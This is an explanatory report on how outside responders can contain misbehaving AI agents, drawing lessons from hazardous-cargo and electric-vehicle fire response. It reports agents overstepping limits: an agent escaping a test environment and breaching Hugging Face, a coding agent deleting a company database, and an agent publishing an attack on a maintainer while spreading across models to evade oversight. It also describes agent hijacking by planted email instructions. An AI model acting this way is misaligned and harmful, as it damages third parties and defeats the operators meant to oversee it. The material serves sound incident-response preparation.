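# Preparing third-party responders for incidents involving autonomous AI agents

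## Who responds when someone else's AI agent misbehaves

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, through software tools, toward a goal. Companies use agents to write code, file expenses and keep servers running. When an agent goes wrong, it can damage computers that belong neither to the developer (the organisation that trained the model) nor to the operator (the person or organisation running the agent). Third-party responders then have to stop the agent, although they neither built it nor run it, and often cannot find out who does. They include security teams, hosting providers that rent out computers, and companies that run platforms such as code-sharing sites.

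In July 2026 the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was an autonomous agent that had worked over a weekend from many short-lived computing environments, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know who owned the agent or which model had powered it. Its staff had by then rebuilt the compromised machines and separately revoked the affected credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agent's owner, OpenAI, asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

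### What an agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness, which others call the scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It helps responders to count credentials as a fifth part, since credentials are often the only part a responder can act on.

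A model takes in text and produces text, and cannot act by itself. The scaffold gives it the goal, the operator's instructions and any notes from earlier sessions, then reads the reply. If the reply calls for an action, the scaffold runs the matching tool, which might send an email, fetch a web page or execute a command. The tool presents a credential to the service it contacts. The scaffold returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask a human. In Anthropic's example of an agent that handles travel expenses, the model without tools could read a receipt but not file it.

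An agent's parts may run in different places. The model may run in the developer's data centre and the scaffold on a rented server, while the tools may act on the services of a dozen other companies. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, the operator can run it too, without the developer's involvement. An agent may also start sub-agents to handle pieces of the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the chains of delegation behind them.

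### Which party controls which part

An organisation that runs every agent in its system can apply every safeguard itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out how easily this changes when a customer or supplier uses an agent for its side of an exchange, because the system then contains an agent that someone else governs.

Even the companies that sell agents seldom control every part of them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold for its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business-software company, provides the scaffold for its Breeze agents, takes the models from OpenAI and leaves much of the configuration to customers. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these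 agents, which run on models its customers cannot inspect. None of these companies has much control over the outside tools an agent calls.

Four companies were involved when an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold was the coding tool Cursor, PocketOS was both operator and victim, and Railway hosted the data. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the agent had presented a valid token, so Railway responded as it would to any automated deployment job. Railway could have refused the command, but nothing in the request marked it as a mistake.

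The usual division of powers looks like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text going into and out of the model, if the model runs on the developer's servers | The operator's access to that model, but not a downloaded copy |
| Operator | Instructions, scaffold logs, and the accounts and credentials it gave the agent | The scaffold, its scheduled jobs and the credentials the operator issued |
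| Hosting provider | The customer's account, the machines running and their network traffic, but seldom their purpose | The machines, their network connections and the customer's account |
| Platform operator | The accounts, tokens and requests that reach its own service | Those accounts and tokens, and whatever the agent posted there |
| Affected organisation | Activity in its own systems, as far as it keeps logs | Its own machines, connections and credentials |

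One company can fill two rows, as Hugging Face did in July. An operator can also run an agent on several developers' models, so that each developer sees only part of what it did. Early in 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, who had rejected its code. The maintainer's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the anonymous operator later told him the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no one company had the full picture.

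### Why switching off one part may not be enough

If a hosting provider shuts down the server running an agent's scaffold, that process ends, but the agent's work may not. A service that accepts a token usually checks only the token, not the machine presenting it, so the work can continue from a second machine if the agent has copied the token there. If the service revokes the token instead, the original process keeps running with whatever other credentials it holds.

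Security teams therefore treat containment and the removal of residual access as separate tasks. Containment means stopping further harm, whether or not anyone has found the cause. Residual access means the working credentials, accounts, copies and scheduled jobs that remain after the agent is shut down. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to create and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, and the agent read its instructions and memory from files at the start of each session. Ending the running session would have left the reminders and files in place. Blocking one model would also have done little, because the operator already had others available.

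Finding all the credentials is hard even for the organisation that owns them. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) drew on his work running the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents. He reported that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in responders' inventories, so when an intruder gets hold of one, the team cannot tell what it gives access to or how to revoke it. He also warned that stopping an agent partway through a job can corrupt data that other systems depend on, and that in some cases containment did more damage than the attacker. Saul's customers could inspect their own systems, but an outsider dealing with someone else's agent has to judge the same risk from a few lines of log.

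The products' own stop controls don't help outsiders much either. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Four agents that ran autonomously had no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. All of these controls are for the user, so a website receiving the agent's requests cannot use them.

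### Three causes that look alike from outside

Journalists often write that an agent has "gone rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word anthropomorphizes agents and obscures important issues. The word is also too imprecise for responders, because it covers three situations with different culprits.

**The agent acts against its operator's wishes.** US agencies call this a control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the standards institute NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses the longer name "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. The definition has two main elements. One or more agents must take significant uninstructed actions, and those actions must compromise the policies, controls or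 security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. A breach inside the developer's own laboratory counts even if nobody outside is harmed, and an unauthorised payment would qualify even without a break-in. The AI system is the source of a control incident, which distinguishes it from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without instruction causes both kinds of incident.

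**The agent carries out a harmful instruction.** Here the agent does what its operator wants. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST workshop presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), gives the example of a state using several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations.

**An outsider hijacks the agent.** In this case, the operator is also a victim. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that the agent is likely to read. For example, an attacker might send a mail-sorting agent an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

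In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent might also delete those logs unprompted to free disk space, or because it had just read an instruction planted on a web page. In each case, the machine would record the same command under the same trusted account.

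The official categories do not settle the matter either, because they group the three causes differently. The NIST presentation of May 2026 puts misuse and malfunction together and treats hijacking separately, as an attack on the AI system. The agencies' practices of October 2026 group hijacking with misuse, because they count a hijacked agent as an instructed one, and treat the agent's uninstructed behaviour separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses one category, "misaligned agent actions", for behaviour that can come from bad instructions, hostile inputs or errors that compound over many steps. Each grouping can help someone decide whom to blame or what to fix, but the Forum's comes closest to what a responder can observe, which is an agent doing something outside its proper scope.

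Sometimes the cause stays uncertain even after the operator has come forward. After reading MJ Rathbun's instruction file and its operator's statement, the matplotlib maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Even if the agent had acted without direction, he could not say whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines in the file, such as "Don't stand down". These are one person's estimates, made by the target of the attack with no activity logs beyond what was public on the code-sharing site GitHub. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he had argued that the answer mattered less than people thought, because either somebody had a cheap and untraceable tool for harassment or software had attacked a person who stood in its way.

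### Acting before the cause is known

Other people hold most of the evidence that would distinguish the three causes. The operator has the instructions and the scaffold's logs, and the developer may have the model's replies. Some of the evidence may not exist because, as Saul notes, nobody can recover prompt logs or records of an agent's decisions if they were never kept. Agents also work fast. The PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds, and the Hugging Face intruder spread through several clusters of machines in a weekend.

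Hugging Face seems, in hindsight, to have acted on the wrong theory. In its disclosure, the company referred to an "attacker" and wondered whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's own and had escaped a test environment without anyone at OpenAI ordering an attack, though the credentials needed revoking either way.

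The cause does affect what the responder does next. The operator of a hijacked agent will probably want to help and needs a warning. An operator who gave the harmful order may start again under a new account, and a phone call tips them off. After a control incident, the operator may have other copies of the agent doing the same thing, so an early call is especially useful. An operator who means no harm may still be slow to act. MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after it published its attack.

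### Four questions, and two older hazards

Four questions apply to every case of this kind:

1. Could the responders tell what they faced?
2. Could they stop it?
3. What did they need from its maker?
4. Who was obliged to supply it?

A readiness checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, now includes a similar question about whether an organisation's response plan covers whom to call and what to request if a vendor's internal test breaches its systems. A plan cannot settle the fourth question, because a responder may know exactly what to request and still have no right to an answer.

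Firefighters have faced all four questions for decades with chemicals, and more recently with electric vehicles. A crew at an overturned tanker did not make the cargo and cannot tell by looking whether water will help or make things worse. At an electric car fire, the battery can still hold a dangerous charge after the car is switched off, and it can catch fire again in the tow yard, where the tow operator becomes the second responder. In both cases, the shipper or manufacturer knew about the danger long before the crew arrived. Lawmakers responded by requiring shippers and vehicle makers to pass on what they know in a standard form before an emergency happens. Both fields now have a long enough record of real emergencies to check whether the information reached the people who needed it.

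## Chemical emergencies: placards, shipping papers and a 24-hour telephone number

The US system for hazardous cargo provides information in roughly the order in which a fire crew can safely get it. The crew first reads a diamond-shaped placard from a distance, then consults a handbook kept in the fire engine, then gets the shipping papers from the driver or train crew, and finally calls a telephone number. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the rules. Most of the duties fall on the shipper, meaning whoever offers the material for transport, which is often the manufacturer but can be a distributor.

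Chlorine shows how the system works. Water utilities disinfect with it, plastics makers use it in bulk, and railroads move it as a liquefied gas in pressurised tank cars. A leak usually produces a greenish-yellow cloud that is heavier than air. The National Response Team (NRT), a group of federal agencies, keeps a *Quick Reference Guide* (2026) for its coordinators. The guide warns that wind can carry such a cloud several miles at dangerous concentrations, and that the gas can collect in low ground and storm sewers.

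### From the placard to a page of instructions

The placard on a chlorine car is a white diamond with a skull and crossbones. The number 1017 appears on the placard or on an orange panel beside it. A United Nations committee assigns these four-digit numbers, so 1017 means chlorine in every country. The crew looks the number up in the Emergency Response Guidebook, which the transport authorities of the United States, Canada and Mexico publish together. The latest edition is from 2024, according to *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*.

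Yellow-edged pages list materials by number, and blue-edged pages list them by name for a crew that has only the shipping papers. The entry for 1017 refers to Guide 124, an orange-edged, two-page spread for gases that are toxic or corrosive and also oxidising. Each guide covers a family of materials that call for the same first actions, so some sixty guides can serve thousands of entries.

In the 2008 edition, *Guide 124* begins with the hazards. The gas may kill anyone who inhales it or absorbs it through the skin, and it does not burn but will support combustion. The guide then gives instructions for fires, spills and first aid. Firefighters may use water spray to divert the cloud but should not aim it at the leak. If they can, they should turn a leaking container so that gas escapes rather than liquid. The page omits the reasons, which a crew in a hurry doesn't need. Water can widen the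 hole because wet chlorine is acidic and corrodes steel, and a litre of liquid chlorine expands into several hundred litres of gas.

A crew that can make out the skull and crossbones but not the number has to use a chart of placards, which leads to Guide 123, for toxic gases in general. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's online copy, *Guide 123* (2024), describes the poisoning hazard in nearly the same words. But its only fire warning is that some of these gases may burn, so a crew without the four-digit number isn't told that the gas will feed a fire. For a crew that can read nothing at all, the Guidebook has Guide 111, on unidentified cargo, which starts with keeping everyone at least 330 feet away.

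### How far back to stand

For gases that are toxic to inhale, green-edged tables give two distances. Inside the first, a circle around the leak, everyone without protective equipment has to leave. The second runs downwind, and people within it should evacuate or shelter indoors. For a small chlorine spill, NOAA lists a circle of 200 feet and a downwind distance of 0.2 miles by day or 0.9 miles by night. A small spill means no more than 55 gallons, so a leaking tank car belongs in a separate table for large spills of six common gases:

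| Chlorine container | Circle around the leak | Downwind by day, wind under 6 mph | Downwind by day, wind over 12 mph | Downwind by night, wind under 6 mph | Downwind by night, wind over 12 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail tank car | 3,000 ft | 6.0 miles | 3.2 miles | 7.0 miles or more | 4.1 miles |
| Highway tank truck or trailer | 2,000 ft | 3.5 miles | 1.6 miles | 4.0 miles | 2.4 miles |
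| Several one-ton cylinders | 1,000 ft | 1.2 miles | 0.6 miles | 2.2 miles | 0.8 miles |

The distances are shorter in a strong wind because moving air dilutes the gas, and longer at night because cool, still air near the ground mixes less.

The circle around a tank car covers about one square mile. The downwind zone is a square whose sides equal the downwind distance, and it covers 36 square miles on a calm day and about 10 on a windy one. An officer who knows the type of container, the time of day and the wind can therefore draw a first evacuation zone without contacting the chemical company.

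The Guidebook prints the assumptions behind its table. For example, the Emergency Response Guidebook's *How to Use Table 3* (2020) assumes that a tank car holds 80,000 kilograms. The distances come from a simulation. For the 2000 edition, Argonne National Laboratory modelled a large set of hypothetical transport accidents and found the farthest point downwind at which the gas exceeded a health threshold in each one. It then sorted the accidents by time of day and size of spill and took the 90th percentile in each category, so one modelled accident in ten would have reached farther than the printed distance.

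For the sudden release of a container's entire contents, the Emergency Response Guidebook's *Introduction to Green Tables* (2020) advises doubling the distances when there is no other information, which would mean 12 miles for the chlorine car on a calm day. Revisions between editions change the distances much less. The Chlorine Institute's *CHLOREP Bulletin 2020 ERG Updates* (2020) shows the calm-day distance for a tank car rising from 6.2 miles in the 2016 edition to 6.3 in the 2020 edition. A responder with an old copy of the Guidebook is therefore not much worse off, though an old copy of most software documentation would cause more problems.

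### What the papers must contain

The placard and the Guidebook identify the material, but responders need the shipping papers to learn how much of it there is and who sent it. A truck driver keeps the papers in the cab, and on a train, a crew member has them.

Federal law also requires written emergency information to travel with the cargo. Under 49 CFR 172.602, which FindLaw reproduces, it must contain at least:

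- the description and technical name of the material
- immediate hazards to health
- risks of fire or explosion
- immediate precautions to take in an accident
- immediate methods for handling fires
- initial methods for handling spills or leaks when there is no fire
- preliminary first aid measures

The emergency response information must be legible, in English and usable away from the package, so that nobody has to approach a leak to find out how dangerous it is. The carrier must keep it where the driver or train crew can reach it immediately. Operators of facilities where the cargo stops on the way have a similar duty.

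The same section allows the shipper to meet the requirement with a separate guidance document, such as a copy of the Guidebook page, as long as it cross-refers to the description on the shipping paper. The written information may therefore contain nothing that the fire crew could not have looked up, and anything specific to the product or load has to come by telephone.

### A number that someone must answer

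The companion section, 49 CFR 172.604, requires the shipper to provide an emergency telephone number (eCFR, *Emergency response telephone number*, as in force in June 2026). Someone must monitor the number whenever the material is in transportation, including storage along the way. The person who answers must either know the material and have comprehensive emergency response information, or have immediate access to someone who does. An answering service, answering machine or pager that requires a call back does not satisfy the rule.

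The 24-hour telephone number and the identity of the company that arranged for it must be easy to find on the shipping paper. PHMSA exempts small quantities and certain goods, such as dry ice, fish meal and wheelchairs, from this requirement. It also exempts battery-powered vehicles, although their makers now write their own emergency guides.

The crew at the chlorine car therefore uses both the Guidebook and the telephone. The guide pages put the calls at the top of the public-safety instructions. On the ammonia page, as reproduced by LANUK, a German state environment agency, the instruction is to call 911 and then the number on the shipping paper. The inside back cover of the Guidebook lists other numbers to call if there is no paper or nobody answers.

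A call about a chlorine leak can bring a trained team as well as advice. The Chlorine Institute, a trade association, organises a mutual-aid scheme called CHLOREP, which can send a team from a nearby producer or user even when another company made the chlorine. The teams have kits built to cap the valves on a standard tank car. A town's fire department could hardly afford to keep that equipment and practise with it for an accident that may never happen there.

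### How CHEMTREC lets shippers share a call centre

A small shipper cannot keep a chemist on the telephone all night, so the law lets it name an outside organisation that accepts responsibility for giving the emergency information. The best known is CHEMTREC, which the chemical manufacturers' trade association set up in 1971. According to J. J. Keller's *Emergency response telephone number and Chemtrec* (2022), many shippers and carriers contract with it to meet their duty under section 172.604.

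A shipper registers with CHEMTREC, pays a fee and sends in its safety data sheets, which describe each product's hazards, along with the names of its own specialists. It then prints CHEMTREC's number on its shipping papers. When a fire officer calls, CHEMTREC's staff find the product's file, pass on the immediate advice and, if the officer needs more, bring one of the shipper's specialists onto the line. The service is free to fire departments. Shippers pay for it because the law requires them to provide an emergency number, and sharing one is cheaper than running their own.

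The call centre has only the information shippers give it, so section 172.604 requires the company registered with it to make sure that information is current before the material is offered for transport. The shipping paper must also carry that company's name, contract number or another identifier. An October 2009 rule (Federal Register, 2009) set out both the written information and the telephone duty. PHMSA had found that when a freight forwarder rewrote the papers and copied the telephone number without the original company's name, a call centre with thousands of clients could not tell whose product was leaking. CHEMTREC's *Emergency Response Number Requirements USA Overview* (2025) now lists the name or identifier among the details a shipper must put on the papers, and repeats that voicemail is unacceptable.

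### Chemicals that stay in one place

Shipping papers don't help responders at a factory or warehouse, where chemicals may be stored for years. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act for these fixed sites in 1986, prompted by a disaster in India. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people living nearby. Neither the residents nor the doctors treating survivors knew what the gas was or what to do about it. The following August, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital.

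The Act required each state to set up an emergency response commission and, under it, local emergency planning committees that include firefighters, officials, companies and residents. Companies must tell these bodies when they hold certain extremely hazardous substances above a set quantity, and must report significant releases immediately. By 1 March each year, companies with hazardous chemicals on site above a set quantity must also send an inventory, called a Tier II form, to the state commission, the local committee and the fire department. The form lists the chemicals' names, amounts and locations.

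Under the Act, the fire department not only receives a form but can also ask to inspect the site, and the owner must let it in and show it where the chemicals are. Local committees can also demand information they need for their plans. All of this can happen long before a fire, but the fire department has to find time for it, and many American fire departments consist of volunteers with other jobs.

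### West, Texas: a hazard on file

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a small town in central Texas. Volunteers from the town's fire department went to fight it. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people, and damaged a nursing home, an apartment building and several schools.

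The company had disclosed the fertiliser on its inventory form for 2012, which listed up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report in January 2016. Its findings about the emergency response mostly concern understanding and preparation. The responders did not realise that ammonium nitrate could detonate in a fire, and they had too little training in hazardous materials and in judging the risk at such a scene. Nobody had planned for a fire at the site, and no one set up a formal command structure when the fire came. Local people mostly associated the business with the danger from its tanks of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas.

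The Board also criticised the technical guidance on ammonium nitrate as limited and conflicting. The Guidebook put the substance under Guide 140, for oxidisers, with a warning that some materials in the group may explode when heated. It advised firefighters to flood the area with water from a distance in a large fire, and to withdraw from a massive one and let it burn if they could not use unattended hoses. This advice is sensible, but a volunteer captain in front of a burning wooden building would have had to decide within minutes that the tens of tons of fertiliser in its bins were reason to withdraw. Later editions added an isolation distance of one mile for when a tank, rail car or truck holding ammonium nitrate is on fire.

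The responders at West could have learned which chemical they faced, and probably knew. They could not have stopped the explosion, and the safest course would almost certainly have been to pull back and evacuate the neighbourhood. They needed someone who understood the product to tell them plainly that a pile of this size, stored in this way, might explode. The Act required the company to declare the chemical and its quantity, and gave the fire department a right to visit, but it did not require anyone to make sure that the volunteers understood what the form implied.

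### East Palestine: advice that stopped short of the commander

At 8:54 p.m. on 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Three tank cars of flammable and combustible liquids broke open, and a fire spread through the wreck. Responders set up a one-mile evacuation zone that affected about 2,000 residents.

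The responders had trouble with the first steps of the system. Fire had made the placards on the derailed cars unreadable. The crew had a list of the train's cargo, which railroads call the consist, but had moved the locomotives about a mile from the wreck for safety. The list took roughly an hour to reach the responders by other routes. Railroads had a phone app, AskRail, for looking up a car's contents, but only responders who had registered beforehand could use it. In the summary of its investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Norfolk Southern's delay in sending the list and Ohio's insufficient training requirements for volunteer firefighters had both contributed to the exposure of responders and the public.

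The more consequential failure came over the next three days. Five of the derailed cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make PVC plastic. None broke open in the derailment, but fire heated four of them, which vented gas through their pressure relief valves until the afternoon of 4 February. The worry then was polymerisation, in which the molecules join into long chains and give off heat. A runaway reaction could have burst a tank car and thrown fragments across the town.

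Norfolk Southern and its contractors told the incident commander, the local fire chief, that such a reaction was under way inside one car. They recommended a "vent and burn", in which a contractor breaches a tank with explosives and burns off its contents in a controlled way. The chief had 13 minutes to decide. He expanded the evacuation zone and agreed. The contractor breached all five cars at 4:37 p.m. on 6 February, sending a black plume over the area.

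Specialists from OxyVinyls, which made and shipped the vinyl chloride, disagreed with the diagnosis. They had told the railroad and its contractors, but the chief did not know this when he decided. They testified that they had been certain no such reaction was happening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). The NTSB later concluded that the railroad and its contractors had misrepresented the danger, and that the vent and burn was unnecessary.

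Norfolk Southern told Inside Climate News that the burn was "the only option to protect the community" (*NTSB Says Norfolk Southern Threatened Staff as They Investigated the East Palestine*). Ohio's governor and the first responders have defended the decision differently, saying that the information they had that day suggested an explosion was probably imminent. Their account is compatible with the NTSB's, because an officer can reasonably choose to burn a tank car when his advisers warn him it is about to explode, and the fault then lies with the advice.

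The Guidebook marks vinyl chloride with the letter P, meaning that it may polymerise explosively when heated. That would have supported the contractors' fears, but it could not have settled the argument because it did not show whether the reaction had begun. The cargo was stabilised vinyl chloride, and judging whether it was still stable after a fire required temperature readings and someone who understood how it behaved.

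There was also enough time to consult the manufacturer's experts, who were giving their views during the two days between the end of the venting and the breaching of the cars. The rules had made a knowledgeable person reachable by telephone, but they did not require the railroad to let the commander hear from that person. He presumably saw no reason to seek a second opinion while the people around him seemed to be the experts.

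### A faster cargo list

Congress ordered better cargo information for trains in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015 and widened the order in 2021. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2024), the rule it finished on 24 June 2024, requires railroads that carry hazardous materials to keep an electronic cargo list and provide it to first responders and emergency officials. The list must show what is in each car and where the car is in the train, and the railroad must update it as cars are added or removed. After an accident, the railroad must send the list to local responders without waiting for a request. This matters most at night in a small town, where the person who needs the list may not know whom to ask.

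The rule gave the largest railroads until June 2025 to comply and smaller ones until June 2026. Before the first deadline, PHMSA issued a Notice of Temporary Enforcement Discretion. The Compliance Center's *PHMSA FRA Notice Issued for Train Consist Rules* cites the notice from a file dated April 2025. Under such a notice, the rule stays in force, but the agency agrees not to penalise some breaches for a time. A railroad that fails to give a responder the list may therefore go unpunished.

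A possible test came on 11 June 2026, when a Norfolk Southern train derailed 29 cars near Wartburg, Tennessee. Nineteen were tank cars of ethanol and other alcohols. Three of these broke open and caught fire, and responders kept a one-mile zone evacuated for about six and a half hours. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, but not yet the time when responders received the cargo list.

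In its proposal for the rule, *Hazardous Materials* (2023), PHMSA conceded that real-time cargo information might not have changed the outcome at East Palestine, Ohio, but argued that any extra time to prepare may reduce the risk. That seems fair. An earlier list might have kept some volunteers farther from the smoke on the first night. It would not have helped on 6 February, when the chief already knew what was in the cars and needed to know whether it was about to explode.

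### What the Guidebook can do without the manufacturer

The Guidebook works because a chemical such as chlorine is the same substance whoever makes it. A government laboratory can calculate evacuation distances years before an accident, and a crew can use them at any hour without contacting the manufacturer. The crew does need to identify the material, which depends on an agreed number displayed where people can see it. AI agents have no equivalent number. A crew that cannot identify a chemical can still start with Guide 111, which gives an initial distance.

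It also helps that nearly all the first actions keep people away from the hazard. Mistakes in these actions are usually survivable. If an evacuation zone is too large, for example, some people spend an unnecessary night in a school gymnasium. Mistakes in handling the container itself are much more dangerous. Whether to cool a tank car, leave it alone or blow it open depends on how hot its contents are, how full it is, which stabilizers the manufacturer added to the product and what the fire has already done to the car. These facts differ from car to car, so a table printed in advance cannot include them.

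## Electric-vehicle fires and the guides manufacturers must file

Most electric vehicles have the battery under the floor. *Electric and Fuel Cell Vehicle Incident Management* (Cundy, 2025), a review for Arizona's state commerce authority, shows two exceptions: the 2021 Jeep Wrangler 4xe, with its battery inside the cabin below the rear seats, and a Gillig city bus with batteries on the roof. A fire crew has to know where the battery is to cool it. A Guidebook page for electric vehicles in general cannot show where it is in a particular model, but the manufacturer can. Since 22 December 2025, US regulations have required most manufacturers to file this information in a standard form before they sell the first vehicle of a model.

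Fires in electric cars seem to be rare. Cundy quotes figures from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire-safety standards and trains firefighters: about 25 fires per 100,000 electric cars sold, compared with about 1,530 per 100,000 cars with combustion engines. The figures do not come from national statistics, and the electric cars are younger on average, so the real gap may be smaller. But if these fires are rare, many crews called to one will never have fought one before.

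### Why disconnecting the battery leaves it dangerous

A battery pack holds many cells, often hundreds, and a cooling system in a single housing. Each cell has a positive and a negative electrode with a thin porous separator between them. The pack can reach 900 volts and powers the motors through contactors, which are heavy switches usually built into the pack.

The contactors should open when the driver turns the car off or when the car crashes severely enough. In most models, a firefighter can also force them open by cutting a marked low-voltage wire. Once they are open, the battery no longer supplies the orange high-voltage cables. Cundy warns that capacitors elsewhere in the car may still hold a charge, and that the motors can generate electricity if the wheels turn, for example during towing.

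Opening a contactor disconnects the battery but does not discharge its cells. Each cell contains everything it needs to release its energy, so a crushed cell can short-circuit internally even when nothing is connected to the pack. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, calls the energy that remains in a battery after a crash "stranded energy." A technician would normally discharge a battery through its own connections, but the crash may have broken them. Stranded energy is the physical counterpart of residual access, which can remain after the agent that used it is gone.

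Stranded energy can electrocute people. The battery pack is electrically isolated from the car's body, so touching a single damaged point normally doesn't complete a circuit. If the crash has also broken that isolation, someone who touches the body or an exposed connector can become part of a circuit.

It can also restart the fire. A short-circuiting cell heats up and sets off its neighbours in a chain reaction called thermal runaway. Claims Journal (2018) explains that the cells contain flammable solvents and oxidised metals that can supply oxygen to the fire. Foam, which puts out petrol fires by smothering them, is therefore a poor choice. Water helps by cooling the cells, but the pack's weatherproof case also keeps out water from a fire hose. Cells that did not burn still hold their charge, and a damaged one may take hours or weeks to get hot enough to ignite.

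### Four fires

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed a study of these risks in November 2020 and published it in January 2021 as Safety Report 20/01. NTSB's *Risks to Emergency Responders from High-Voltage, Lithium-Ion Battery Fires* (2021) summarises it. The investigators examined three fires that followed high-speed crashes and one that started during normal driving, and reviewed manufacturers' guides for responders. All three crash-damaged batteries reignited after firefighters had put them out, but the fourth battery did not.

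The first crash happened on 25 August 2017 in Lake Forest, California, where a driver doing 82 mph in a residential area lost control of a Tesla Model X and hit a garage. Firefighters put out the fire, but about 45 minutes later the car began giving off heavy white smoke. According to a 2021 article in Claims Journal, 200 gallons of water a minute did not stop it. The crew propped the car up on blocks to reach the underside, raised the flow to 600 gallons a minute and needed another 45 minutes, which could have used as much as 27,000 gallons. The battery reignited when the car was pulled onto a flatbed tow truck. In all, the crew spent six hours spraying the car.

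When a Tesla Model X hit a freeway barrier at 71 mph on 23 March 2018, firefighters in Mountain View, California, had advantages few departments have. They had trained for battery fires at Tesla's nearby factory in 2014, and Tesla engineers came to the scene. The crew put out the flames within minutes with about 200 gallons of water and foam, although the NFPA advised plain water, and possibly thousands of gallons of it. The engineers removed about a quarter of the cells, and firefighters escorted the tow truck to the yard while the battery popped and hissed.

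According to the fire department, the car caught fire twice more within 24 hours and again six days later. The department's chief told other departments that the battery held "stored energy that is frankly unstable", Electrek (2018) reported. A crew had to drain the remaining charge to make the wreck safe. Tesla's advice at the time was to use large amounts of water and to watch the battery with a thermal camera for at least an hour. An hour of monitoring would have been too short in Mountain View, even though Tesla staff were at the scene on the freeway.

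A Tesla Model S crashed at 116 mph in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on 8 May 2018. The fire crew used 200 to 300 gallons of water and foam, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The battery reignited while workers were removing the car and again when the car reached the storage yard, but responders quickly put out the fire each time. The fourth car, another Model S, caught fire in West Hollywood, California, that June after other drivers warned its owner about smoke.

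Four fires can show what may go wrong, but not how often it happens. All four cars were Teslas, which made up about 80% of US electric cars at the time. The Board was studying battery fires rather than Tesla's design, and it also looked at fires in other makes, including a Chevrolet Volt that burned three weeks after a government crash test in 2011.

### Thirty-six guides with the same gap

At Lake Forest, the battalion chief told investigators that his crews had consulted emergency response guides and searched online for guidance. This is one of the few documented cases of a crew using the guides at a fire, and the crews evidently did not find enough in them to stop the reignitions.

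The Board assessed 36 guides against eleven questions. Ruffo (2021), in *NTSB Thinks EV Emergency Response Guides Do Not Help Fight EV Fires*, reports that only the guides for the Mitsubishi Outlander plug-in hybrid and a Proterra electric bus had specific instructions for a fire in the battery pack. None of the 36 explained how to reduce the risk from stranded energy. The guides for the Volkswagen e-Golf, the Volvo XC60 plug-in hybrid, a Van Hool bus and a Smith delivery van each satisfied one of the eleven questions.

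Some news reports give different totals. Claims Journal reports that none of the guides from 36 manufacturers had vehicle-specific instructions for battery fires, whereas Reuters' *U.S. safety board urges automakers to improve EV fire response guides* reports that most lacked them. Ruffo's count of 36 vehicles, two of them with instructions, is probably right, because the Board sent its recommendation to only 22 manufacturers.

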